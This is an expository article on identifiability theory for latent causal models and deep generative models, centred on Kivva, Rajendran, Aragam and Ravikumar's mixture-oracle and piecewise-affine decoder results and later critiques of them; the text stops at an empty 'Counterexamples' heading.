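# Pradeep Ravikumar's identifiability theory for latent causal models and deep generative models

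## What identifiability is and why it matters for interpreting a representation

A statistical model is identifiable when no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data, so that unlimited data would determine which setting is correct. Statisticians encountered models without this property decades ago in factor analysis, a method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden factors. Machine learning researchers have returned to identifiability because they want to know whether the data determine the features a neural network learns. Suppose that a network trained on pictures of objects has an internal feature that looks like "size", with high values for large objects and low values for small ones. If any other model that fits the pictures equally well would also contain that feature, then the pictures determine it. If not, the feature may be an accident of one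 training run, and any explanation of the network that relies on it is shaky.

Pradeep Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon University has worked on this question with Bohdan Kivva, Goutham Rajendran and Bryon Aragam, who were all at the University of Chicago when the group published its main results. *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions for recovering discrete hidden causes and the causal graph among them. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions for recovering the latent space of a broad class of neural generative models.

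### Models with hidden variables

A latent variable is a quantity that helps generate the data but is not recorded. The simplest case is a mixture model, which first draws one of several components and then draws the data from that component. In a set of unlabelled photographs of cats and dogs, for example, the latent variable is the species. When there are several latent variables, they may influence one another. A causal graph represents these influences as a directed graph without cycles, with arrows from causes to effects. In the 2021 paper by Kivva and colleagues, arrows run between latent variables or from latent to observed variables, but never between observed variables. They chose this set-up because in an image the dependence between pixels matters much less than the dependence between the objects or concepts the pixels depict.

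A deep generative model draws latent variables z from a simple distribution, the prior, and passes them through a neural network f, the decoder, to produce data x = f(z), usually plus some noise. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains such a decoder together with a second network, the encoder, which estimates z from x. Training brings the model's distribution of x close to that of the real data but gives no comparable assurance about z. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) write that after training, the distribution over x is meaningful but the other distributions the VAE has learned are in general "quite meaningless".

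Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish generation, which is judged by whether the model reproduces the distribution of the data, from understanding, which is judged by the quality of the latents themselves. Identifiability is necessary for understanding but not for generation, so someone who only wants new pictures loses little without it.

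### The definition, and a rotation that breaks it

A model with parameters θ produces a data distribution p_θ. The model is identifiable if the map from θ to p_θ is injective, meaning that p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′. Identifiability depends only on the model, so changing the training method cannot make a non-identifiable model identifiable.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, since a long enough run of tosses reveals that probability. The second example replaces the coin with a computer program that draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" when the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with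 a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so this model is not identifiable, however many times the program is run.

The example that matters most for neural networks involves a rotation. Let Z = (Z₁, Z₂) be two independent standard Gaussian latents and let the data be X = AZ for some matrix A. Take the A that gives

X₁ = 2Z₁ and X₂ = Z₂.

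Then X₁ has variance 4, X₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Now let R be a rotation by 45 degrees and use AR in place of A. To two decimals, the new model is

X₁ = 1.41Z₁ − 1.41Z₂ and X₂ = 0.71Z₁ + 0.71Z₂.

The variance of X₁ is 2 + 2 = 4, that of X₂ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. These values completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the two models produce the same distribution of data. Replacing A with AR leaves the distribution unchanged for every rotation R, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix and the covariance ARRᵀAᵀ therefore equals AAᵀ.

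But the latents differ a good deal. In the first model, the data point (2, 1) comes from the latents (1, 1), and each latent affects only one measurement. In the second, it comes from (1.41, 0), and each latent affects both. A researcher who fitted the second model would report that the second factor is at its average for this data point, a colleague who fitted the first would report that it is one standard deviation above average, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

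A VAE with a standard Gaussian prior has the same problem. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that rotating the latents and undoing the rotation in the decoder's first layer leaves the distribution of x unchanged.

### Grades of identifiability

Most users don't need strict injectivity, because two models that differ only in the order of their latents are effectively the same account of the data. Researchers therefore speak of identifiability up to a transformation, meaning that any two parameter settings that produce the same data distribution differ only by a transformation of a specified kind. If the latents z and decoder f of a deep generative model fit the data, then for any invertible map h, the latents h(z) and the decoder f′ = f ∘ h⁻¹ fit it equally well, since the new decoder first undoes h. An identifiability theorem limits which maps h are possible under given assumptions about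 the prior and the decoder.

Kivva and colleagues use two main grades of identifiability. The weaker, identifiability up to an affine transformation, requires that h(z) = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a shift. The stronger, identifiability up to permutation, scaling and translation, also requires A to have exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so h can reorder, rescale, flip and shift the latents but cannot mix them.

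To see what each grade licenses, let the true latents be size and colour, each on a numerical scale. Under the affine grade another model may use the coordinates

a = size + colour and d = size − colour.

An object with size 3 and colour 1 has a = 4 and d = 2. The decoder for a and d recovers the original values as (a + d)/2 and (a − d)/2 and draws the same picture. No information is lost, and anyone who knows the sizes of a few objects can recover size by linear regression on a and d. Straight lines in one latent space are also straight in the other. But neither a nor d measures size alone. Raising a from 4 to 6 while holding d fixed makes the object both larger (size 4) and differently coloured (colour 2).

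Under the stricter grade, a rival model could use, say, 5 − 2 × colour as its first coordinate and half the size as its second. The order, units and direction have changed, but one coordinate still depends only on size, so a person can name it. Claims such as "this feature encodes size" need this grade or something near it, while the affine grade is enough for claims about the latent space as a whole.

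### The impossibility result for nonlinear models

The Gaussian prior caused the problem in the linear example, and dropping it helps. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the points (Z₁, Z₂) fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where one coordinate must be close to zero when the other is near its extreme. The rotated coordinates are no longer independent, so the rotation can be detected. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover linearly mixed, independent, non-Gaussian latents up to their order and scale.

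Replace the matrix A by an arbitrary invertible function and the remedy fails. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, reported that an unrestricted mixing function always leaves infinitely many solutions, and their journal paper of 1999 became the standard reference for the result. The core of the argument is a construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in 1952. For two observed variables, keep x₁ and replace x₂ by

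g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Suppose we have data on people's heights and weights. We keep each person's height and replace the weight by its percentile among people of the same height. That percentile has the same uniform distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. Height and percentile could therefore be two independent latents that generated the data through an invertible function. The same construction works if we keep weight and turn height into a percentile, or start from the sum of the two. Applying an invertible function to each latent separately can then give it any continuous distribution, so even knowing the distributions of the true latents would not help. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, because independence alone would let any observed variable count as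 an independent component.

The theorem also covers dependent latents. In Khemakhem and colleagues' version, every random vector z has a transformation g that turns it into independent standard Gaussians. Applying g, rotating by any matrix M, and then applying the inverse of g gives g⁻¹(M g(z)), which has the same distribution as z but is generally a complicated nonlinear scrambling of it. So the rotation problem exists for every prior if the decoder is flexible enough to absorb the scrambling. The theorem leaves open what happens when the decoder is restricted.

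### How iVAE used auxiliary information

Khemakhem and colleagues instead left the decoder almost unconstrained. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, requires a second observed variable u, such as a class label or a time index, for each data point. Earlier work on nonlinear ICA had used known time segments this way, and then auxiliary variables in general; iVAE brought the idea to VAEs. The latents must be independent of one another given u, and their distributions must change with u.

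Suppose the pictures of objects come from several shops, and each picture is labelled with its shop. Within each shop, size and colour are independent Gaussians, but their spreads vary from shop to shop. The covariance of size + colour with size − colour equals the variance of size minus the variance of colour. In a shop where sizes vary more than colours, the sum and difference are therefore correlated, so they cannot be the independent latents the model requires. With only one shop, one could rescale the latents to equal spread and then rotate them, and they would still be independent. Several shops rule this out if the ratio of the two spreads differs between them, because no single rescaling then equalises the spreads in every shop.

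The proof uses a similar argument. It assumes that each latent has an exponential-family distribution given u, a large class in which the log-density contains a statistic T(z) multiplied by a weight λ(u). If two models give x the same distribution for every u, their log-densities are equal at every u. Subtracting this equality at a reference value u₀ from the equality at another value cancels every term that depends on x alone, including the one that measures how the decoder stretches space, and leaves linear equations in the statistics. With n latents and one statistic each, n + 1 values of u (three shops in the example with two latents) with sufficiently varied weights give enough equations to show that one model's statistics are an affine function of the other's.

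Under further conditions, the matrix in that function only reorders the latents, so each latent is recovered up to a function of that latent alone. This is weaker than recovery up to scaling. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models, one recovers only the squares of the latents. There is an exception when the latents are Gaussian and only their means change with u, because rotations of the latents then can't be ruled out.

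In a simulation with five latents and 40 known segments, using data built to satisfy the theorem, iVAE reached a mean correlation coefficient (a score from 0 to 1 for how well two sets of latents match) above 0.95 against the true latents, while an ordinary VAE and two variants of it failed to recover them. *I Don't Need u* (2021) explains that the guarantee for a trained iVAE requires infinite data, an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, and an optimiser that finds the global maximum. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their original claim for discrete data after finding an error in the proof. iVAE also needs recorded values of u, a requirement that the 2022 paper by Kivva and colleagues removes by restricting the prior and the decoder.

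### Why the authors want such guarantees

Kivva and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting identifiability. Without it, they warn, retraining a model after a small change to the data or training settings may produce a wildly different model, which makes results hard to replicate. They add that accountability and transparency are often legal requirements in medicine, law and finance, so it is a problem that nobody can guarantee which features a network will learn.

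The argument from retraining is more direct than the one from accountability. If a model is not identifiable, two training runs can end at different parameters that fit equally well, although an identifiable model can also come out differently twice if data are scarce or the optimiser gets stuck. Accountability requires more than uniqueness. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis needs latent variables that mean something, and Moran and Aragam are clear that identifiability does not supply meaning. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a dataset, yields well-defined factors that are often hard to interpret. Even "size" may mean physical size, file size or population size, and outside information such as concept labels is needed to settle which. Recovering the latent variables can also be undesirable. Kivva and colleagues observe in their 2021 paper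 that if the variables are private facts about people, the paper's results imply that published data can leak them.

*Neuro-Causal Models*, Aragam and Ravikumar's chapter in a compendium on neuro-symbolic AI, joins the two lines of work into one architecture. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and relations among them. In this architecture, the symbols are discrete latent variables at the top, connected by a causal graph of any shape. They determine the distribution of continuous latents, which a neural decoder turns into raw data. For the pictures of objects, the symbols might be the kind of object and its material, with size and colour as continuous latents. The aim is to infer the symbols and their relations from the raw data, without knowing beforehand how many symbols there are or what values they take. Aragam and Ravikumar argue that the graph constrains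 the model enough for identifiability while the neural network keeps it flexible.

The causal part of this is harder than the rest. Even the full joint distribution of two dependent symbols does not determine which is the cause and which is the effect, because it factors in either direction: P(u₁)P(u₂ | u₁) = P(u₂)P(u₁ | u₂). Further assumptions can determine the direction of some or all of the causal arrows. The chapter relies on passive observation throughout and describes using data from interventions and multiple environments as an important direction for later work.

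## Recovering hidden causes by counting mixture components: the 2021 paper

Kivva and colleagues' 2021 paper assumes that every hidden cause is discrete. Suppose a clinic has several test results for each patient but no diagnoses. The hidden variables H₁, …, H_m are the diseases a patient may have, and the observed variables X₁, …, X_n are the test results, each a number or a vector of numbers. Arrows run from diseases to test results and from one disease to another. The clinic does not know how many diseases there are, how many values each can take (for example, absent, mild or severe), or which tests each one affects.

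The paper answers these questions by counting mixture components. A disease that is either present or absent divides the patients into two groups, and a test it affects has a different distribution in each group. If two such diseases affect a test, its distribution has four components, one for each combination. The number of components is therefore a clue to the number of causes, and comparing the counts for different sets of tests shows which causes they share.

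### The oracle and the four assumptions

The authors separate the causal problem from the statistical one by assuming a mixture oracle, a procedure that takes any set S of observed variables and returns the number of components k(S) in the distribution of S, along with each component and its weight.

Even a perfect oracle is not enough to determine the causal structure. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) points out that a single hidden variable with enough values can produce the same mixture as several hidden variables. Kivva and colleagues therefore add four assumptions, each of which rules out one way of changing the hidden variables without changing the data.

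The "no twins" assumption is that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same observed variables. Twins could always be merged into one variable whose values are the pairs of their values. The maximality assumption is that no hidden variable in the true graph can be split into two that affect different sets of observed variables. The authors assume this because they want the most informative graph when several fit.

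Nondegeneracy requires that every combination of hidden values has positive probability and that, for any set S of observed variables, different combinations of values of its hidden causes give S different distributions. In the paper's counterexample, half the patients score low on two tests, a quarter score high on the first only, and a quarter score high on both. Two independent diseases could produce this pattern if the first raises the score on test 1 and the two together raise the score on test 2. Nondegeneracy excludes this explanation because disease 2 makes no difference to patients without disease 1. The pattern could also arise if disease 1 raises the score on test 1, disease 2 raises the score on test 2, and only patients with disease 1 can get disease 2. Nondegeneracy excludes this explanation too, because one combination of diseases never occurs.

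The subset condition is that no hidden variable's set of observed children is contained in another's. Suppose the condition fails because H₁ affects only X₁, while H₂ affects both X₁ and X₂. Suppose also that the two causes are independent and each equals 1 with probability 2/3. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 of H₁ for patients with H₂ = 1, the same four components remain with the same weights, so the data do not change. But H₁ now equals 1 with probability 2/3 when H₂ = 0 and 1/3 when H₂ = 1, so the two causes are now dependent. The swap cannot be detected because the only test that depends on H₁ also depends on H₂.

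The subset condition is weaker than the common assumption in topic modelling that each topic has an "anchor word" that occurs in no other topic. It allows every observed variable to have several causes.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, states that under the four assumptions, the oracle and the distribution of X determine both the graph of arrows from hidden to observed variables and the joint distribution P(H) of the hidden variables. The names of the hidden variables and of their values remain arbitrary.

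If P(H) is faithful to the graph over the hidden variables, meaning that it has no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies, then P(H) determines the graph up to Markov equivalence. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. The chain H₁ → H₂ → H₃, the reversed chain and the fork H₁ ← H₂ → H₃ are equivalent, because each implies only that H₁ and H₃ are independent given H₂. The collider H₁ → H₂ ← H₃ is not equivalent to them, because it implies that H₁ and H₃ are independent without conditioning on H₂. P(H) therefore determines the direction of some arrows but may not determine others. The paper lists other standard assumptions that could replace faithfulness, such as independent noise or equal error variances.

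### An example with three causes

One example in the paper has three binary causes and three observed variables. H₁ affects X₁ and X₂, H₂ affects X₁ and X₃, and H₃ affects X₂ and X₃. No observed variable depends on only one cause, so the anchor-word assumption fails, but the subset condition holds.

Under nondegeneracy, k(S) is the product of the numbers of values of all the hidden variables that affect S. Each X has two binary causes and hence 4 components. Any two of the X's have all three causes between them and hence 8 components, and so do all three X's together. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the inclusion-exclusion rule for overlapping sets then gives the size of the overlap. For X₁ and X₂ the calculation is

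log 4 + log 4 − log 8 = log 2.

The causes that X₁ and X₂ share thus have two joint values, which means one binary cause. The other two pairs give the same answer. For the triple, the rule gives

3 log 4 − 3 log 8 + log 8 = 0,

so no cause affects all three. X₁ has no private cause either, because the two causes it shares with X₂ and X₃ already account for its 4 components. The counts alone have given the number of hidden variables, their sizes and all six arrows to the observed variables. Had the overlap of X₁ and X₂ been log 4, it could have meant one four-valued cause or two binary ones with the same children, and the no-twins assumption would have decided for the former.

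With more variables, the algorithm looks for a largest set of X's with a non-zero overlap. Such a set must be the full set of children of exactly one hidden variable. The algorithm records that variable, subtracts its contribution from all the counts and starts again.

The next step is to find P(H). The oracle gives the weights of the eight components over (X₁, X₂, X₃), but not the combination of hidden values that each component belongs to. To match them, the authors use a map L, which lists the component of each variable that each of the eight projects onto. The middle columns of the table show L, with an arbitrary numbering of the components, and the last column shows the solution.

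| Component | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | (H₁, H₂, H₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |

H₁ does not affect X₃, so two components that differ only in the value of H₁ must have the same entry for X₃. Equal entries for X₃ therefore pair the components that differ only in H₁ (1–6, 2–4, 3–7, 5–8). Similarly, equal entries for X₂ pair those that differ only in H₂ (1–3, 2–5, 4–8, 6–7), and equal entries for X₁ pair those that differ only in H₃ (1–5, 2–3, 4–7, 6–8).

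Component 1 can be labeled (0, 0, 0) because the labels are arbitrary. Its partners for H₁, H₂ and H₃ are components 6, 3 and 5, so these are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The state (1, 1, 0) differs from component 6 only in H₂ and from component 3 only in H₁, so it must be component 7, the only one paired with 6 for H₂ and with 3 for H₁. The same reasoning gives 8 for (1, 0, 1), 2 for (0, 1, 1) and 4 for (1, 1, 1). Each component's weight is then the probability of its state. For example, the weight of component 7 is the probability that H₁ and H₂ are 1 and H₃ is 0.

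The pairing relies on the subset condition. Isolating a change in H₁ requires looking at the observed variables that H₁ does not affect. Every other hidden variable must affect at least one of these, or a change in it would go unnoticed there, just as a change in H₁ does.

### The faster algorithm

The search for overlaps may need the count for every set of observed variables. With 30 variables, that is more than a billion sets. Kivva and colleagues also give a version that uses only single variables, pairs and triples, of which there are 4,525.

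From these counts, inclusion-exclusion gives the overlap of every triple, and the algorithm arranges the results in a three-way array, or third-order tensor, M. The entry M(i, j, k) is the total log-size of the causes that X_i, X_j and X_k share. In the example, measured in units of log 2, M(1, 1, 1) is 2, M(1, 1, 2) is 1 and M(1, 2, 3) is 0. Let a_h be the column of zeros and ones that marks the children of the hidden variable H_h, and let w_h be the logarithm of its number of values. Then

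M = Σ_h w_h (a_h ⊗ a_h ⊗ a_h),

because H_h contributes w_h to an entry exactly when all three variables are its children.

Splitting M into such terms now gives the columns. If the columns are linearly independent, the split is unique and Jennrich's algorithm finds it. The algorithm forms two different weighted sums of the slices of M and multiplies one by the pseudo-inverse of the other, which gives a matrix with the columns a_h as eigenvectors. The columns in the example, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), are independent. According to Theorem 4.8, the whole step takes time at most proportional to n⁴.

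Linear independence implies that there are no more hidden variables than observed ones. The method is fast only for recovering the graph. The table of P(H) has at least 2^m entries, so the time needed to fill it in at least doubles with each additional hidden variable.

### The simulations

Real data come without an oracle, so the authors substituted K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a given number of clusters. They chose the number by the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. They also checked the counts against one another, since the count for a set of variables must be a multiple of the count for each of its subsets. If X₁ seems to have 6 to 8 components, X₂ 4 to 6 and the pair 20 to 26, the only count for the pair that fits is 24.

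The test data came from random graphs with one to four hidden and three to eight observed variables, all built to satisfy the subset condition and linear independence. Of 724 runs, about 17% failed, roughly half of them while estimating the counts and the rest because the later steps produced no graph. The authors report the other 600, half with 10,000 samples and half with 15,000. They measured errors by the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. On graphs of 3 to 25 arrows, the average distance ranged from 0 to 1.33 across problem sizes, and the worst single run had a distance of 6. The authors separately counted the correct arrows that the search left without a direction.

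These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Each observed variable was a vector of five numbers, the centres of its components lay on a sphere of radius 1, and the standard deviation within a component was at most 0.1 in any direction. Most components were therefore compact and far apart, which suits K-means. In a minority of runs, Jennrich's algorithm failed numerically, and the fallback method took the true number of hidden variables as an input.

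### Does the oracle exist?

Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, object that no mixture oracle can exist for many kinds of data. For example, suppose a yes/no test comes out "yes" for half the patients. Tossing one fair coin per patient would give this result. So would picking at random, for each patient, between two biased coins with a 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of "yes", since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The first explanation has one component and the second has two, but no amount of data on this test alone can distinguish them.

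Looking at several tests together does not always help. In Lee and Gu's example, H₁ affects H₂, X₁ and X₂, while H₂ affects only X₃. Both causes are binary, so the oracle should return four components for the three tests. But the tests are independent once H₁ is fixed, so two components, one for each value of H₁, describe the data just as well. Within each component, the distribution of X₃ is itself a mixture of two distributions, but one can detect this only by knowing something about their shapes.

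Kivva and colleagues do rely on such knowledge. They note that the oracle exists whenever the mixture is identifiable, and they list families for which earlier work had proved identifiability: mixtures of Gaussians, Gamma distributions, exponential families and product distributions, and well-separated nonparametric mixtures. This resolves the objection for Gaussian measurements. But the list is too broad as stated, because the distribution of a coin toss belongs to an exponential family and the two-coin example shows that its mixtures are not identifiable.

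The nonparametric case matters most for the paper's claim to generality. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (Aragam, Dan and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, established this case by letting the components have almost any shape. Without further conditions, the components cannot be identified, because one can cut any distribution into pieces and call them components. Assuming that the components have well-separated means is not enough, because a mixture of three Gaussians can be regrouped into two components in three ways, and the means can be far apart in all of them.

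Aragam and colleagues solve the problem by fitting a mixture of many more Gaussians than there are true components, sorting these Gaussians into K groups, and treating each group as an estimate of one component. The true mixture is identifiable if, as the number of Gaussians grows, the correct grouping can be determined from the fitted Gaussians alone. They show that this works when the true components are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Gaussians from different groups are then at least twice as far from each other as Gaussians from the same group, and a clustering rule that repeatedly joins nearest neighbours finds the groups.

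However, their identifiability theorem assumes the number of components K is known, whereas the 2021 algorithm uses the oracle mainly to find that number, which must be exact. If the oracle returned 7 instead of 8 for X₁ and X₂ in the example, the overlap would be log(16/7), which is not the log-size of any set of causes. The oracle therefore remains an assumption when the components have arbitrary shape and their number is unknown.

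### Results without an oracle

Lee and Gu prove identifiability from the distribution of X alone. They assume instead that every hidden variable is binary, that P(H) is faithful to the graph, and that each observed variable has a different distribution for each combination of its causes' values. The observed variables can be of any type, including yes/no answers.

They also need more observed variables. With K hidden variables, it must be possible to order K of the observed variables so that the first has a single cause and each later one adds exactly one new cause, whether or not it shares any of the earlier ones. The same must be possible with K other observed variables. They call this the double triangular condition. It allows far more arrows than the usual requirement that each hidden variable have two observed children of its own. In Lee and Gu's example, the TOEFL reading test, no question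 measures the skill "synthesize and organize" by itself, but the condition still holds.

Under this condition, no model with fewer binary hidden variables can produce the same data. If each hidden variable also affects something outside the two sets, the arrows to the observed variables are identifiable for a given K. With the subset condition, P(H) is also identifiable, as is the graph among the hidden variables up to Markov equivalence. The proof also uses a tensor, but its entries are the probabilities of the observed outcomes rather than logarithms of counts. The joint pattern of many yes/no answers has enough information to separate two coins, unlike a single answer.

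Lee and Gu also show that when the observed variables are categorical, a model can be recovered from the data only if every hidden variable has at least three observed children. Each cause in the 2021 paper's example has only two. The example is solvable with an oracle, but its model could not be recovered from the data if the three X's were categorical.

Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, relax the graph condition further. In each of the two sets, every hidden variable needs an observed child assigned to it, but that child can have any other causes. They also assume a known type of distribution for each observed variable, such as Gaussian, Poisson or yes/no, and a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, an observed variable's predictor must be higher when all the variable's causes are present than when any is missing. Their result is generic, meaning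 that it can fail on a set of parameter values with measure zero. They extend it to hidden variables with more than two ordered values, and prove that their estimation procedure finds the correct arrows to the observed variables and the correct Markov equivalence class as the sample grows.

Both groups found that the published code of the 2021 paper performed much worse than their own methods. With three hidden and eight observed variables, Lee and Gu found that the code got about 11 of the 24 possible arrows to the observed variables wrong, little better than guessing, while their method got fewer than 2 wrong. The code also often found 2 components where there were 8. With five hidden variables, Zhang and colleagues report an average structural Hamming distance of 22 to 24 for the code and 0 to 1.4 for their method.

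Neither comparison is quite fair. Lee and Gu specified in advance that the hidden variables were binary, as they acknowledge, and started their fitting algorithm from a blend of 70% true parameters and 30% noise. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, all the causes of an observed variable had equal effects, so the variable had the same distribution whether only the first cause was present or only the second. This violates the 2021 paper's nondegeneracy assumption, and even a perfect oracle would have counted three components where the algorithm needs four. Still, counting components is a weak point in practice as well as in theory, because real measurements often look more like Zhang and colleagues' heavily overlapping components, which had means between −1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, than like the compact clusters of the 2021 simulations.

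Later work gives more support to the subset condition. Lee and Gu prove that it is necessary in their setting unless one adds a monotonicity condition. Monotonicity fixes the meaning of each label, which prevents the swap described earlier. Kivva and colleagues use the subset condition again in their 2022 paper, where the discrete causes sit above a continuous latent space.

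## Recovering the latent space of a deep generative model without labels: the 2022 theorem

In the iVAE example, every picture had a label for the shop it came from. Suppose the labels are lost and nobody knows how many shops there were. Kivva and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that the pictures alone can still determine the latent space if the latents are Gaussian within each shop and the decoder is piecewise affine.

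### The model

The model has three layers, U → Z → X. U is an unobserved discrete state, such as the shop, and has the role that H had in the 2021 paper. It may consist of several discrete variables that depend on one another. Given U = u, the continuous latents Z have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_u and covariance matrix Σ_u, so overall Z follows a Gaussian mixture with one component per state. The decoder then produces the data,

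X = f(Z) + ε,

where ε is independent noise with a known distribution. Knowing that distribution, one can work back from the distribution of X to that of f(Z), so the rest of the argument ignores the noise.

A piecewise affine f divides the latent space into regions and applies a single affine map in each. Neural networks with ReLU or leaky-ReLU activations are piecewise affine. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, while leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant such as 0.01. The theorem also requires Z to have no more dimensions than X.

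The model is otherwise flexible. It has no preset number of mixture components or network size. Size and colour may be correlated even within one shop. With enough components or a large enough network, the model can approximate any distribution of data. Several existing VAEs with mixture priors, such as VaDE, closely resemble it.

### What the data determine under each assumption

The theorem consists of several results. The first three in the table build on one another, and the last can be added to any of them.

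| Assumption | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| f is weakly injective | The distribution of Z, up to an affine transformation |
| Given U, the latents are independent and have distinct variance ratios | The distribution of Z, up to the order, scale and shift of the latents |
| U satisfies adapted versions of the 2021 conditions | The number of discrete variables in U, their numbers of values and their joint distribution |
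| f is continuous and injective | The decoder f, up to an affine transformation |

Weak injectivity requires that, in some small region of data space, every point f can produce comes from exactly one latent point. It also requires that the points that come from infinitely many latent points form a set of measure zero. Elsewhere, f may map two latent points to the same data point. The affine ambiguity cannot be removed under these assumptions, because an affine change of the latents leaves Z a Gaussian mixture and the decoder piecewise affine.

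The second row requires two states of U for which the ratio of a latent's variance in one state to its variance in the other is different for every latent. Suppose size has variance 4 in shop 1 and 1 in shop 2, while colour has variance 1 in both. The ratios are then 4 and 1. Now suppose a fitted model uses a = size + colour and d = size − colour instead. In shop 1, a and d each have variance 5, and their covariance is 3. In shop 2, each has variance 2, and their covariance is 0.

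Multiplying the first covariance matrix by the inverse of the second gives a matrix with 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by 4 and the direction (1, −1) by 1, without turning either. In the direction (1, 1), a and d rise together, which is what happens when only size changes. In the direction (1, −1), a rises while d falls, which is what happens when only colour changes. The two directions therefore separate size from colour. In general, if the fitted latents are AZ + b, then

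(AΣ₁Aᵀ)(AΣ₂Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A(Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹)A⁻¹,

and the eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of A. Had both ratios been 4, the matrix would have stretched every direction equally and singled out none.

Once the latents are separate, they can replace the test results in the 2021 paper. The earlier method needs measurements that are independent given the hidden causes, which is true of size and colour but not of a and d. The conditions, including the subset condition, now concern which latents each discrete variable affects. The mixture oracle is no longer an extra assumption, because the components are Gaussian and Gaussian mixtures are identifiable. The 2022 paper's example is MFCVAE, a clustering VAE in which each discrete variable controls its own continuous latents, so the subset condition holds automatically.

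A leaky-ReLU decoder is injective for almost all weights if no layer is narrower than the one before. An ordinary ReLU decoder often isn't, because ReLU sends all negative inputs to zero. If only a negligible set of data points comes from more than one latent point, the data still determine the decoder f up to an affine map on each connected region where f is injective, but the affine map may differ between regions.

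The theorem also covers an ordinary VAE, whose prior is a single standard Gaussian. The first row is trivial in this case because any two Gaussians differ by an affine map. The last row still gives a nontrivial result, that a continuous, injective, piecewise affine decoder determines the latents up to a rotation or reflection. Kivva and colleagues note that this case already follows from known results on ReLU networks.

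### How the proof works

If f were a single affine map, X would be a Gaussian mixture and the result would be immediate. The proof shows that f is affine on some small region and that this region is enough to establish the result.

If a decoder leaves negative numbers unchanged and triples positive ones, then for negative x the density of the data equals the density of Z. Suppose a second model, with decoder g and latents Z′, produces the same data, and g doubles its input in this region. Then for negative x, the density of the data also equals the density of 2Z′. Z and 2Z′ are both Gaussian mixtures, so their densities are analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so Z and 2Z′ have the same distribution, and Z′ is distributed as Z/2.

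The general proof is the same, with a ball instead of the interval and arbitrary affine maps instead of doubling, except that it must first show that both decoders are invertible in the same region. Weak injectivity provides such a region for f, and a counting argument shows that g is invertible there too. At a typical data point x, the density is a sum of terms, one for each latent point that the decoder sends to x. Each term has the formula of a complete Gaussian mixture. Extending that formula to all of space and integrating it gives 1, so the integral of the whole sum is the number of latent points sent to x. Both models have the same density near x and therefore the same count, so if f sends only one latent point to x, g does too.

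The proof uses only two properties of Gaussians, that their densities are analytic and that affine maps turn Gaussians into Gaussians, so it extends to mixtures from other exponential families with both properties. However, it requires knowing the density exactly in the small region, and the paper gives no estimate of how many samples would be enough in practice.

After an affine change of the rival's latents, both models have the same Z, and the map S = g⁻¹ ∘ f preserves the distribution of Z. Recovering the decoder then requires showing that S is affine. Suppose that S applies different affine maps on the two sides of a wall. By continuity, the two maps agree on the wall, and the analytic argument shows that each of them, extended to the whole space, preserves the mixture. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, explains that the maps can then differ only by a shear or a reflection. A shear cannot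 preserve the mixture, because repeating it would stretch the mixture without limit. If the maps differed by a reflection, S would fold the space along the wall, which injectivity rules out.

### Counterexamples

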